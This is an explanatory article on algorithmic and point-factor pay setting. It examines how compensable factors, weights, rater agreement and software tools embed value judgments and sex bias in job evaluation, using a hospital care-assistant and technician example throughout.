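# Algorithmic pay setting and the value judgments in compensation models

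## What a pay model does and where judgment enters

Algorithmic pay setting is the use of explicit rules, on paper or in software, to work out what people should earn. Factory managers were scoring jobs on paper by the 1940s, before offices had computers. Employers now run similar calculations, and some quite different ones, in payroll systems, machine-learning tools and apps that assign gig work. A pay model, in the broad sense, is any such rule that turns facts about a job or a worker into a recommended wage, raise or grade. Only part of the resulting number is a measurement, though it is easy to mistake the whole for one.

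A hospital that employs care assistants and machine technicians has to decide what each should earn. The care assistant washes and lifts patients, works nights, and is often the first to notice that someone is getting worse. The technician keeps the ventilators and scanners running and needed a longer technical training to do it. The hospital can measure things such as weeks of training, kilos lifted, hours worked at night and the price of the equipment, but it has no standard for how much a kilo lifted should count relative to a week of training.

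Suppose managers rate both jobs from 1 to 5 on technical training and on physical and emotional demands. The technician's job gets 4 for training and 2 for demands, and the care assistant's gets 2 and 4, so each job totals 6. If the hospital counts training double, the technician leads by 10 to 8, and if it counts the demands double, the care assistant leads by the same margin. More accurate ratings would not settle the disagreement, which is over how much the hospital ought to pay for training compared with those demands.

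One solution would be to pay each job for what it adds to the hospital's output. In *Wage-Adjustment Approaches to Overcoming Discrimination*, a chapter of the 1981 report *Women, Work, and Wages*, a US National Academies committee reporting to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found this impractical for all but a few jobs. The committee also used a hospital as its example, noting that someone would have to measure the relative contributions of nurses, orderlies and maintenance workers when nobody agreed on how to measure hospital output. Hospitals have far more data now, but data does not remove the difficulty. If a patient would have died without the care assistant, and would also have died without the technician, each of them accounts for the whole recovery, and any split of the credit is a convention.

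The committee concluded that no absolute standard of job worth exists "nor, in our society, is likely to exist". Job worth reflects value judgments about which features of work deserve pay, and these differ between industries and even between firms. The committee did not infer that pay is arbitrary, though. Once an employer has decided what it pays for, it is a factual question whether it applies those criteria equally, whatever the sex or race of the people in the job. The committee thought it difficult, but possible in principle, to compare very different jobs in this way. A pay model can therefore go wrong in two ways. The hospital may miscount the night shifts, or it may put the wrong price on them, and better records would fix only the first error.

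### Three kinds of pay model

An employer can set pay based on the content of the job, what other employers pay for it, or the individual worker. The table has separate rows for the two forms of individual pricing because they have little in common.

| Pay model | What the employer wants to know | Input | Number returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job evaluation | What is this job worth? | A description of the job, rated on chosen features | A points total or a grade |
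| Market pricing | What do others pay for it? | Surveys of pay for similar jobs elsewhere | A wage or pay range for the job |
| Merit pay | What does this worker deserve? | A rating of the worker's performance | A percentage raise or a bonus |
| Personalised pay | What will this worker accept? | Data about the worker, such as offers taken before | A wage for that worker, sometimes for a single task |

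Job evaluation ignores who holds the job. The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, treats this as the defining point in *What is a gender-neutral job evaluation and classification?* and lists skills, responsibility, effort and working conditions as the criteria, which practitioners call "compensable factors". In the most common design, the point-factor method, raters score the job on each factor, multiply each score by a weight and add up the points. The hospital calculation was a point-factor scheme with two factors. Its result is a number of points, which still has to be converted into money.

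Market pricing sets wages directly from what other employers pay for similar jobs. Suppose, with invented figures, that other hospitals nearby pay technicians $32 an hour and care assistants $19. Market pricing returns roughly those two wages. The practical case for it is strong, because a hospital that pays technicians well below the going rate will struggle to keep them. But the National Academies committee noted that a going rate does not always exist. Firms fill many jobs only from within, and when one employer is the biggest in town, it may largely set the local rate itself. Past discrimination can also have lowered a market wage, and an employer that copies the wage carries the effect of that discrimination into its own pay.

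With equal weights, job evaluation gives the two hospital jobs the same score, while market pricing puts them $13 an hour apart, and neither calculation contains a mistake. The principle of comparable worth holds that different jobs of equal evaluated value should get equal pay (the term in European law is "work of equal value"), so under that principle the two jobs should be paid the same. An employer who follows the market has decided that the equal scores should not determine pay. Under either method, someone has made that choice outside the calculations.

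Merit pay and personalised pay both result in different pay for people who do the same job, but on different grounds. Under merit pay, a care assistant with a high rating might get a 4% raise while a colleague gets 2%. Personalised pay, familiar from apps that price each ride or delivery, can instead target the worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay that worker will accept. A care assistant who badly needs the Saturday shift may get a lower offer for it than a colleague who does not, however good she is at the work. Critics call this algorithmic wage discrimination or surveillance pay.

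Commercial products often blend the kinds. The Washington Post's *Can you trust AI with your next pay rise?* describes Syndi, an AI agent from the software company Syndio, which uses internal pay policies and market rates to recommend a salary offer for an individual candidate. *На сколько вам повысят зарплату?* ("How much will your pay go up?") (Antipov, 2026) describes IBM's Compensation Advisor, which uses an employee's skills, how scarce those skills are and the employee's time in the post; a manager then sets the raise. Blending is reasonable, since most employers care about all of these things, but it makes the result harder to challenge. A candidate who gets a low offer cannot tell whether it reflects a low grade for the job, a weak market or something about herself, unless the employer keeps the parts separate and is willing to show them.

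### Status, fairness and merit

Three values run through the choices in all these models.

Status is rank or prestige treated as worth. Employers rarely write it into a model on purpose, but it can enter through the people who supply the inputs. The National Academies committee found that bias can enter job evaluation when someone writes the job description and when someone rates it. A rater who thinks anyone could do caring work will score it low on skill, and the low score then looks like a finding about the job. As of 1981, the committee knew of no study that had tested whether job descriptions were accurate. There is still a case for leaving an existing order of jobs mostly alone. The committee thought a scheme built on current wages had an advantage for employers and many employees, because it preserves customary pay relationships and disrupts less than a new hierarchy would. Whether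 preserving those relationships is prudent or defers to prestige depends on how they came about.

Fairness in pay includes equal pay for work of equal value and consistency, meaning that the same facts lead to the same pay whoever the worker is. People also want a procedure they can accept, with criteria they can see and some way to object. An employer can meet one of these demands and fail another. Software that scores every care assistant's job too low by the same rule in every hospital is consistent but still undervalues the work. A committee of managers and union representatives may reach a settlement that everyone accepts but that still pays two equally demanding jobs differently.

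Rewarding merit can mean rewarding contribution, effort or talent, and a manager's ratings can differ depending on which is meant. For example, a care assistant with lighter patients and a gift for the work may attend to more patients in a shift than a colleague on another ward who works harder with heavier patients. Rating contribution by patients attended favours the first assistant, while rating effort favours the second. Rating talent would require finding out how each would do on the other's ward. Rating forms seldom make clear which of these a score of "4 out of 5" is for.

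Rewarding merit also conflicts with treating employees equally. In 2026 some US employers were giving everyone the same percentage increase, known as a "peanut butter raise". Fortune (2026) reports that these raises are partly a response to complaints that merit raises are subjective and prone to bias. It also quotes Hannah Yardley, an executive at the employee-recognition company Achievers, who said that people who contribute more will feel a uniform raise is "equal, but not fair". Achievers sells software for rewarding employees, so she has a commercial interest in the question, but her objection is a valid one. It depends, however, on ratings that measure contribution fairly. If the ratings are biased, the employees who feel short-changed by a flat raise may be the ones the bias used to favour.

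### The order of the decisions

An employer building a pay model chooses which features of a job to pay for, how much each feature counts, and how to convert a score into a wage. If the scores and actual pay disagree, the employer may have to defend its choice in court. It then decides how to rate workers for raises and promotions, whether to ask a language model for a pay figure, and whether data about an individual worker may affect that worker's pay. Finally, it has to check the results for unfair differences between groups and decide what notice and reasons to give workers and how much say they get.

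### How far software does this work

The broadest evidence comes from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) presents the results, which cover algorithmic management, or software that wholly or partly does a manager's work. According to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026), the polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024, and mid-level managers answered for workplaces of 20 or more people. The managers answered questions about 15 possible uses of software, which the researchers grouped into instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers.

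The OECD's summary brief reports that 90% of US firms had at least one of the 15 tools, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the US managers said their firms had ten or more. Stan reports that European firms typically had three to five.

The 90% figure does not measure how many American firms set pay by software. The definition includes tools that only collect data about workers, many of the tools involve no AI, and setting a wage is not among the 15 uses. The closest item is software that rewards good performance, and its wording doesn't specify whether the reward is money. Stan gives 83% for the United States and 13% for Europe on that item. For software that sanctions poor performance, the figures are 67% in the United States, 4% in Europe and 1% in Japan. Because the countries differ so much, the averages over all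 six countries in the OECD's brief, 23% for rewarding and 14% for sanctioning, don't describe any one of them very well.

Stan attributes the gap to law and says the OECD does too. The OECD's brief is more guarded. It mentions regulation as one reason firms hold back from tools with serious consequences for workers, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and the dialogue between them. One survey round cannot separate the effects of these factors. Europe's stricter rules may well explain most of the gap, but Japan's figures are lower still, and there the brief points to a less digitalised business sector.

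Managers who used the tools mostly liked them, and 60% said the quality of their decisions had improved. US managers commonly believed that the software reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase. The survey recorded these opinions but did not check the decisions themselves. Nearly two-thirds of users also reported at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody could say who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic.

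Newer figures specific to pay come from the consultancy Marsh and its subsidiary Mercer, which advise employers on pay. Mercer's *Results of the July QuickPulse® US Compensation Planning Survey* (2026) covers just over a thousand employers. PLANSPONSOR's *Employers Plan to Continue With Moderate Pay Increases in 2027, per Marsh* reports that 70% used at least some automation in determining compensation and only 1% had reached an advanced level. The most common uses of AI were recommending merit raises (50%), matching jobs to levels (49%) and market pricing (43%). WorldatWork, an association of pay specialists, gives 53% for matching jobs to levels and 38% for market pricing from the same survey, so these figures are better read as about half and about two-fifths.

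Mercer's Canadian figures are lower, with 57% of firms reporting some automation. In Canada, 43% used AI to plan annual raises, but only 21% used it to analyse pay equity, that is, to check for unfair differences in what people earn. The American reports lack this comparison.

Other surveys suggest a slower start. HR Dive reports one in which 57% of respondents had not begun to experiment with AI in "total rewards", the trade's term for pay and benefits together. This need not contradict the 70%, since automation includes tools that don't use AI, such as spreadsheet macros. Antipov notes that in a Marsh survey of 450 organisations, published on 1 December 2026, more than half of US companies were considering AI for pay planning, which does not mean they were using it yet. Speed is a large part of the appeal for firms that have gone ahead. The chemical company Albemarle says that its own agent,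 Comp-Pilot, cut the time to work out a salary offer from days to minutes.

All these surveys probably miss some pay models, because managers may not think of them as tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, a policy memo addressed to US states, argues that software mostly affects pay through settings in timekeeping and payroll systems, such as rounding rules, bonus thresholds and automatic deductions. The memo acknowledges that pay based on monitoring data may not yet be widespread beyond gig work. As an example of an ordinary setting, it cites a federal class action in which workers at Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system, alleged that their employer automatically deducted meal breaks from their paid time, even when they had missed the break or had to cut it short.

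## Choosing which features of a job to pay for

Before an employer can base pay on a job's content, someone has to write that content down and decide which parts of it count. The *Informational Manual on Industrial Job Evaluation Systems* (1943), which the US War Manpower Commission compiled from textbooks and company manuals, sets out the procedure. Employers who use the point-factor method still follow much the same steps.

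### From a description to a score

The first step is to write a job description. An analyst can give the worker a questionnaire, interview or watch the worker, or ask only the supervisor, and the choice affects what the description includes. A ward manager who goes home at six may not know how often the care assistant is the one who notices overnight that a patient is getting worse. Workers' own accounts can also be inaccurate. *Equal pay for work of equal value*, by the New Zealand economist Prue Hyman (1988), cites considerable evidence that women tend to under-describe their jobs and men to over-describe theirs.

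Next the employer chooses the factors. Managers can decide for themselves which features matter, copy the factors other firms use, or draw up a list from all their own job descriptions. Copying is quick. The War Manpower Commission cited a survey that found the same five headings in every existing scheme: mental effort, skill, physical effort, responsibility and working conditions. But copying assumes that headings chosen elsewhere suit the firm's own jobs. Starting from the firm's own descriptions takes longer but is more likely to catch a feature that matters in only one job. Schemes in use at the time had from 3 to 50 factors, and the Commission thought that more than 15 or 20 was almost certainly too many.

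Each factor then needs defined levels. In the Commission's example for education, a job gets one point if it requires grammar school or less, three if it requires three or four years of high school, and five if it requires a college degree. Raters read the job description, pick a level for each factor and add up the weighted points. A care assistant's biology degree adds no points unless the job requires one.

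Raters can score only what the factors cover. If the hospital has no factor for dealing with distress, the care assistant gets no credit for it, however carefully the raters score the job.

### Factors from the machine shop

The people who drew up the early factor lists mostly had factories in mind. Job analysis grew out of the time studies that the engineer Frederick Taylor began in 1881 in the Midvale Steel Company's machine shop. In *Compensation*, Azevedo and Scoville (2001) credit Merrill Lott with the first point-factor plan, in the mid-1920s. Lott promised the "scientific determination of wage rates on the basis of services rendered" in the subtitle of *Wage scales and job evaluation*.

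That promise sounds inflated now, but the idea was a real advance on earlier practice. Azevedo and Scoville describe employers who paid women less on the grounds that they would marry and leave, and paid married men more because they had families to support. Once employers rated the job instead of its holder, they could no longer use those reasons, at least officially.

According to the industrial engineering blog post *Job Evaluation* (2018), A. L. Kress developed a point plan for the National Electrical Manufacturers' Association in the 1930s, and the National Metal Trades Association later adopted it. The original plan had four main headings: skill, responsibility, effort and working conditions. In *Making the Grade*, the electrical workers' union UE calls the Metal Trades Association a group of employers "determined to stop unions" and treats the plan as one of the tools it used against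 them. Azevedo and Scoville note that the new industrial unions also needed a way to manage pay differences, because they organised skilled and unskilled workers in the same plant. A plan written for employers could therefore be useful to unions too.

Those four headings are broad enough to cover the work on a hospital ward, but the problem is the definitions under them, which people wrote to fit the jobs they were evaluating. In a metalworking plant, responsibility tends to mean responsibility for machines, and bad conditions mean heat, dirt and the risk of losing a finger. An Australian women's legal group that Hyman quotes complained that evaluators had traditionally given a lot of importance to manual labour, bad working conditions and responsibility for plant and machinery, and asked why looking after a machine should count for more than looking after a person.

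A rating scale that General Foods used in the late 1930s shows how much the definitions of factors can decide before anyone rates a job. The scale had ten factors and covered both office and factory jobs, and the War Manpower Commission reprinted it as a model. Responsibility meant the job's effect on the company's gains or losses, in dollars, and the top level was for jobs where that effect might reach $50,000. The scale had a separate factor for tact but none for emotional strain, so a rater who wanted to credit strain would have had to count it under "physical or mental fatigue".

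Some of the levels on that scale were circular. General Foods told raters to reserve the highest level of previous experience for important supervisory or technical jobs. The lowest level for quality of work was "for all low grade jobs" with little need or opportunity for care or skill. Raters therefore had to know a job's rank to work out the score that would determine its rank. The instructions openly brought status into the pay model, though probably nobody meant any harm by it. The examples were there to help raters be consistent.

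The war then spread these plans far beyond the firms that had designed them. The National War Labor Board had to hold down wages across the country, but it could not easily control rates that employers had set haphazardly. War production had also created thousands of new jobs with no established rate. Herbert Northrup, a former hearing officer for the Board, recalled in a 1984 paper for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that he had handled numerous cases with 50 or more disputes over wage differences. Job evaluation gave the Board a rule that it could apply to all of these disputes and that employers and unions could then apply themselves.

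Congress, with encouragement from business, later wrote the headings into the Equal Pay Act of 1963, which defined equal work by skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions. Donald Schwab, a business professor who also wrote for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, traced the Act to the same source.

### The Hay charts

Job evaluation plans designed for factories did not describe managers' work well. In the early 1950s Edward Hay, who had co-written a 1941 manual on job evaluation, and his colleagues developed a method that could. Their guide charts score a job on three factors: know-how (the knowledge and skill the job needs), problem solving (the kind of thinking it calls for) and accountability (the responsibility it carries). Evaluators add working conditions only where they seem relevant. By 1984 about 1,800 private organisations in the United States were using the job evaluation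 and pay survey services of Hay's firm.

Problem solving is a percentage of know-how, on the reasoning that people think with what they know. Hyman gives the formula, with K for know-how, P for the problem-solving percentage and A for accountability:

total = K + (P% of K) + A

The sociologist Ronnie Steinberg described to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights a worked example in which a supervisor of keypunch operators scored 152 for know-how, 50 for problem solving (about a third of 152) and 66 for accountability, for a total of 268. Because the problem-solving score is a fraction of the know-how score, any skill that the evaluators leave out of know-how lowers both. If they had overlooked 30 points of know-how in the supervisor's job, the total would have been about 40 points too low.

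Steinberg, who directed New York State's study of comparable pay, thought that the charts overlooked the skills that women's jobs tend to need. According to a 1985 critique by Steinberg and Lois Haignere, which Hyman quotes, one set of charts could give managerial know-how five times as many points as human relations skills, and technical know-how seven times as many. In *Social Construction of Skill* (1990), Steinberg argued more broadly that definitions of skill are socially constructed under particular historical conditions and biased towards jobs held mostly by men.

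Another problem Hyman found is that the scale's points for human relations rise with the technical and managerial know-how the job requires. A ward manager can therefore earn more points than a care assistant for calming the same angry relative, because the rest of the manager's job requires more know-how.

Hay's consultants conceded part of this in a paper for a 1986 seminar in New Zealand. They said a review had found that the system did not recognise the accountability that goes with lower-level jobs and gave the wrong weight to mental effort in assessing working conditions. Both problems fit the history of the system, which was built to measure managers' jobs and later applied to everyone else's.

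Employers can also write their own factors. According to Workforce, a trade publication, two of the three former divisions of the chemical company Bayer had used the Hay method, and the new company replaced it with a version whose headings included "improvement opportunity" and "contribution". Changing the headings changes what the employer rewards, but someone still has to decide whose work counts as a contribution.

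### When responsibility means rank

Many plans measure responsibility by the number of people a job supervises and the amount of money it controls, because the employer already has these figures. An organisation chart records more or less the same things, so a plan that relies on them will tend to rank jobs as the chart already does. Hyman describes a plan from the consultancy Price Waterhouse that assessed both the results of decisions and the degree of authority entirely in financial terms.

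This can leave jobs lower down without credit for delegated work. Suppose a ward manager signs off the ward's budget, while a clerk compiles it, chases missing invoices and catches mistakes. The chart assigns responsibility for the budget to the manager. If the manager delegates more of the work, the clerk's job becomes more responsible in practice, but the manager may keep all the points.

The sociologist Joan Acker saw how hard this is to change when she took part in an attempt to bring comparable worth to Oregon's state employees. She found that the state had described men's jobs more specifically than women's. Rubery (2019), in *Joan Acker and Doing Comparable Worth*, recounts that the exercise failed because management tried to marginalise the unions. Acker concluded that gender and class inequalities reproduce each other. In *Hierarchies, jobs, bodies* (1990), she extended the point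 to organisations in general, arguing that assumptions about gender underlie the documents people use to construct them.

Many of the jobs that women do are near the bottom of the chart, so raising those jobs' scores to pay women more also narrows the gap between workers and supervisors. The two effects would be hard to separate, but a manager with no objection to paying women more may still object to narrowing the gap.

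There are good arguments for paying for accountability, though. A finance director's bad decision can cost an employer more than all the mistakes a clerk makes in a career. People who accept accountability for such decisions usually want to be paid for it, and an employer that refuses may not find anyone good to take the job. Critics who want a nurse's responsibility for patients to count towards pay also rely on the principle that the consequences of someone's work matter.

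The defence supports including a factor for consequences, but it does not show that headcount and budget are good measures of them. A care assistant controls no money and supervises nobody, but if the assistant fails to notice that a patient has stopped breathing properly, the patient may die. A hospital could define its levels by how serious a mistake in the job would be and how likely it is that someone else would catch it in time. The finance director would still score highly on that scale, and the care assistant would no longer score near zero.

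Alvin Bellak of Hay Associates defended job evaluation on different grounds in his paper for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. He granted that no one, including his firm, could prove that any method of job evaluation was inherently valid. He thought the results were valid only to the extent that the people they affected found them credible. He pointed to San Jose, California, where the city and the union agreed in advance to use the Hay system, and a committee of men and women, both managers and non-managers, rated the jobs. Such agreement is worth having and makes a scheme far easier to run. But people may find a ranking credible because it matches the hierarchy they are used to, which is what the critics object to.

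An employer can also avoid the comparison by using separate plans for different kinds of jobs. Bellak wrote that large, diverse organisations had historically used two or more plans, with different factors for the factory, the office and management. Each plan may suit its own jobs better than a common one would. But if the hospital rates care assistants on one plan and technicians on another, it never finds out how the two jobs compare. Steinberg and Haignere argued for a single plan across each employer for that reason.

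### The EU's fourteen subfactors

The 2026 EU guidelines on gender-neutral job evaluation are an attempt to keep the old headings and rewrite what goes under them. EIGE's *Factor and subfactor plan* divides the four factors from the EU's Pay Transparency Directive into 14 subfactors. The last column below applies them to the two hospital jobs.

| Factor | Subfactors | What could earn points in the hospital |
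|---|---|---|
| Skills | Knowledge; interpersonal and communication skills; problem-solving; planning and organisation; physical skills | The technician's training; the care assistant's way with frightened patients |
| Responsibility | People; goods and equipment; information; financial resources | The technician's ventilators; the care assistant's patients |
| Effort | Mental; psychosocial and emotional; physical | The technician's concentration during a repair; the care assistant's lifting and exposure to grief |
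| Working conditions | Physical, psychological or emotional environment; organisational environment, including hours and travel | The technician's electrical hazards; the care assistant's infections, threats and night shifts |

Every subfactor has levels from 0 to 5 except knowledge, which goes up to 8 to match the European qualifications framework. Emotional effort is the most visible departure from the factory plans. EIGE defines it as the energy needed to manage a job's psychological and interpersonal demands, such as staying composed and supporting people in distress. A job that occasionally involves upset people is at level 2, and one with constant exposure to highly emotional situations is at level 5.

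EIGE separates emotional effort from communication skills and from risks in the work environment, which raters might confuse with it. An emergency room nurse uses a communication skill when she explains a procedure clearly, and emotional effort when she stays calm and kind while the family shouts. If people regularly threaten her, that is a risk in her environment. Each earns points under its own subfactor, and EIGE warns raters against counting the same thing twice.

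Hyman reprints a list that Steinberg and Haignere drew up in 1985 of work that evaluators often overlooked in women's jobs. It includes rapid finger movements, calming upset people, protecting confidentiality, constant noise and taking orders from several people at once. The EU plan covers almost all of these. EIGE also tells raters not to treat a conversation with a senior leader as more valuable than one with a patient, and not to dismiss a skill because it seems to come naturally to women.

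The plan is still open to some of the older criticisms, because the highest levels of several subfactors describe senior management. Level 5 for planning involves setting the organisation's direction, level 5 for communication involves leading communication strategies, and level 5 for money involves complete responsibility for finances across the organisation. Level 5 for responsibility for people does include complete responsibility for the well-being of patients or children, but EIGE ends the description by saying that the job carries responsibility for all of an employer's staff, or for a large share of them if the employer is big. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether a care job belongs at level 5, based on the first part of that description, or at level 4, based on the last part.

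Raters assessing working conditions must also assume that the employer obeys health and safety rules. The purpose is sensible, since an employer should fix an illegal hazard instead of paying people to put up with it. But a care assistant in a hospital that breaks the rules by understaffing its wards gets no points for the extra danger.

Even with better definitions, job evaluation still depends on value judgments. The Equal Pay Coalition's *Job Evaluation and Equal Pay*, a campaigners' guide, calls it "neither objective nor scientific" and describes it as a tool that can serve various ends. Schwab, who had doubts about comparable worth, similarly told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that job evaluation helps to achieve whatever idea of fairness its administrators want.

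### How far raters agree

Even when the factors are settled, two people can read the same job description and score it differently. Madigan (1982) tested how much this matters in *Job Evaluation as a Determinant of Job Worth*, a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University. Four analysts studied 20 jobs and rated each by three methods. These were a locally developed plan, a standard guide-chart plan with three factors, and the Position Analysis Questionnaire, which uses a statistical formula to convert answers to 187 items into a value for the job.

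The raters agreed well by the usual standard, which is the correlation between their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell exactly together. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 on the local plan, 0.93 to 0.98 on the questionnaire and 0.72 to 0.93 on the standard plan. The methods also correlated highly with each other when Madigan averaged the four raters' scores. He then converted the scores into pay grades, once with 9 grades and once with 12.

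| Methods compared | Correlation | Same grade, of 20 jobs (9 grades) | Same grade, of 20 jobs (12 grades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local plan and standard plan | 0.95 | 11 | 8 |
| Local plan and questionnaire | 0.95 | 9 | 7 |
| Standard plan and questionnaire | 0.85 | 9 | 4 |
| All three | – | 6 | 3 |

With 12 grades, all three methods agreed on only 3 of 20 jobs. One job ranked sixth on the local plan, seventh on the standard plan and first on the questionnaire. Raters using the same method also disagreed. On the local plan, two raters gave a job the same grade only about half the time, and their grades differed by two or more in about a tenth of cases.

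High correlations and different grades can coexist because a correlation describes the order of all the jobs together, while a grade depends on where one job's score falls. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in a single score, is

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − r)

where r is the correlation between raters. In Madigan's data, an r of 0.95 gave a standard error of about 42 points on a 1,000-point scale. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it is about 165 points wide. If each grade covers 100 points, one job could plausibly belong in any of three grades. With an r of 0.90 it could be any of four.

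This was a small study, and any set of grade boundaries will separate some jobs with nearly equal scores. Most disagreements between methods were by a single grade. But the care assistant's grade determines her pay, and a consultant who reports only a correlation of 0.95 has not shown that the grade is right.

Madigan also noticed that when a job's total did not "make sense" beside the totals for other jobs, raters tended to go back and change the factor scores until it did. As a result, they agreed more about the totals than about the factors that were supposed to produce them. Three of the raters partly confirmed this when he talked to them afterwards, and he thought the practice was common among practitioners. Raters who do this are ranking whole jobs by their sense of where each belongs and filling in the factor scores to match. Some of the high correlation may therefore reflect a shared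 view of how the jobs should rank.

An employer can guard against this by having raters score one factor at a time across all the jobs, without seeing the totals, and by keeping the original scores. If the committee later changes a score, it should have to cite something in the job description that justifies the change.

### Tests for sex bias

Campaigners for comparable worth have long suspected that raters mark a job down if mostly women do it. In a 1984 review for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, Schwab reported that experiments did not support this suspicion. There were few experiments, and he had co-written two of them. He also acknowledged that some differences between raters looked systematic and depended on who was rating and in what setting.

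Even if these results are right, they are less reassuring than they seem. A fair test of bias in rating must change only the sex of the people in the job, so raters work from the same duties and factors. Such a test cannot detect bias in the factors themselves. If the form has no line for emotional effort, raters will give nothing for it whether they think the care assistant is a man or a woman. Schwab himself thought rating errors probably mattered much less than earlier choices, such as which factors to use and whose pay to treat as correct.

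Knowing what a job pays can also bias a rater. Hyman describes a "halo" effect in which a rater who knows that a job is well paid assumes that it must be demanding in other respects. If employers have underpaid women's jobs in the past, even a rater with no prejudice about women could perpetuate the underpayment. Hiding current pay from raters is an easy precaution, although in a small organisation most of them will know it anyway.

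### Software that describes and grades jobs

Matching jobs to levels was among the most common uses of AI for pay in Mercer's 2026 survey of US employers. The questionnaire in Madigan's study was an early step toward automating this work, because a formula calculated the final job values. Pairs of raters differed by two or more points, on five-point scales, on about a fifth of the applicable items, yet the resulting job values correlated at 0.93 or higher. Madigan pointed out that many of the differences had little bearing on a job's value, which is a fair explanation. It also means that consistent job values are poor evidence that the raters described the jobs accurately.

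Software can be more consistent than a committee. But if a developer trains it on the employer's existing grades, it will reproduce the existing hierarchy, and a high rate of agreement with those grades will show only how closely it does so. To test the software, an employer needs a comparison that does not depend on the existing grades, such as the grades that two separate committees reach from full job descriptions with the pay removed. If software also writes the descriptions, the people who do the jobs should check them for missing work before anyone assigns a grade.

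A simple way to test whether the software responds to the status of a job's title is to change the title, keep the duties the same, and see whether the grade changes. Hyman reprints an Australian list of paired titles for men's and women's jobs, including "assistant manager" and "manager's assistant", "technician" and "operator", and "office manager" and "typing supervisor".

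## Deciding how much each feature counts

Once the hospital has rated its jobs on each factor, it needs weights to combine the ratings into a single score. An employer can set the weights in advance, based on what it wants to pay for, or estimate them statistically from what its jobs already pay. Practitioners call the statistical approach policy capturing, because it makes explicit the policy behind existing pay.

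*Description of Selected Nonfederal Job Evaluation Systems* (1985), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers eight employers and includes both approaches. Idaho, Connecticut, Washington State, Minnesota, the city of San Jose and AT&T used declared weights. The Salt River Project, an Arizona utility, derived its weights from its existing pay. JByrons, a chain of department stores in Florida, chose its factors in advance but derived the weights.

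### Declaring the weights

In a scheme with 1,000 points and five levels for each factor, a job's score is

score = 1,000 × Σ wᵢ × (Lᵢ ÷ 5)

where wᵢ is the weight of factor i, Lᵢ is the job's level on that factor, and Σ means adding up over all the factors. The weights total 100%, so a job at level 5 on everything scores 1,000.

*Promoting Equity* (Chicha, 2008), a guide for the International Labour Organization (ILO), gives a set of example weights without recommending them to anyone in particular. The table applies these weights to the two hospital jobs, using invented levels.

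| Factor | Weight | Care assistant: level | Points | Technician: level | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 32% | 3 | 192 | 4 | 256 |
| Effort | 19% | 5 | 190 | 2 | 76 |
| Responsibility | 39% | 3 | 234 | 4 | 312 |
| Working conditions | 10% | 4 | 80 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 100% | | 696 | | 684 |

The care assistant scores slightly higher. If the hospital instead uses weights of 35%, 8%, 50% and 7%, the care assistant gets 646 points and the technician gets 740. The order reverses even though the job descriptions and ratings are the same.

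Weights of 50% for responsibility and 8% for effort are unusual. According to Chicha, most experts accept 20–35% for skill, 25–40% for responsibility, 15–25% for effort and 5–15% for working conditions. Even within those ranges, the hospital's choice of weights can produce anything from a 20-point lead for the technician to a 90-point lead for the care assistant. With these factor levels, the care assistant leads whenever four times the effort weight plus three times the conditions weight exceeds 100%. A consultant who says the weights follow normal practice has therefore not shown which job should score higher.

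The 12-point lead in the table is also smaller than the typical rating error in Madigan's study, which was about 42 points. The hospital should therefore treat 696 and 684 as a tie. Chicha likewise advises against giving weight to a difference of a few points.

A factor's weight can also be a poor guide to its influence. Responsibility has twice the weight of effort in the table, but the two jobs differ by one level on responsibility, worth 78 points, and by three levels on effort, worth 114. If raters put nearly every job at level 3 or 4 for responsibility, that factor will do little to separate jobs, however important the employer says it is. An employer can check this by calculating how many points separate its actual jobs on each factor.

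The employer must also decide how many points each level is worth. The formula above uses equal steps, so the levels of a factor with a maximum of 120 points are worth 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120. If the points double at each level instead, the levels are worth 7.5, 15, 30, 60 and 120, and the top level is worth 16 times the bottom one instead of five times. Chicha recommends equal steps because increasing steps widen the gap between entry-level jobs, which women often hold, and senior jobs, which men more often hold. An employer might reasonably reply that the step from level 4 to level 5 really is bigger, but it should then have to explain why, since otherwise it is just paying more for rank.

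### Where declared weights come from

Chicha advises employers to base their weights on the organisation's purpose. A day-care centre should give a high weight to responsibility for people, and a public works department to responsibility for equipment. She recommends looking for that purpose in documents, because everybody has their own idea of it. The committee should set the weights only after it has rated the jobs, so that raters cannot favour a job by rating it highly on a factor they know will count for a lot. It should also avoid looking at current wages.

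This is sensible, but an organisation's purpose seldom determines an exact weight. A hospital exists to care for patients, and both the care assistant and the ventilators keep them alive. Chicha's example gives 15% to financial responsibility, 12% to responsibility for people and 5% to emotional effort. A hospital that copied these weights would value complete responsibility for money three times as much as the highest level of emotional effort.

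Chicha also proposes a test for sex bias. The committee marks each subfactor as male or female, depending on whether men's or women's jobs tend to get high levels on it, and compares the average weights of the two groups. In her first hypothetical example, five male subfactors average 12.4% and four female ones average 7.5%. The committee then gives more weight to job knowledge, communication and responsibility for people, and the averages move to 10.6% and 9.75%. She says the employer has to justify the original gap, but she does not treat it as proof of discrimination.

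The test is quick and worth doing, but the averages depend on how finely the committee divides its factors. If it merged communication with responsibility for people, the average female weight would rise even though no job's maximum score changed. A safer check is to recalculate every job's total under several defensible sets of weights and see which jobs change position.

A committee with equal numbers of men and women may not solve the problem either. In *Sex bias in job evaluation*, Cooper, Doverspike and colleagues (1987) asked men and women to rate the importance of ten factors and found that the rater's sex explained little of the variation in the ratings. Women may be as likely as men to undervalue emotional effort if both learned what to value from the same workplaces.

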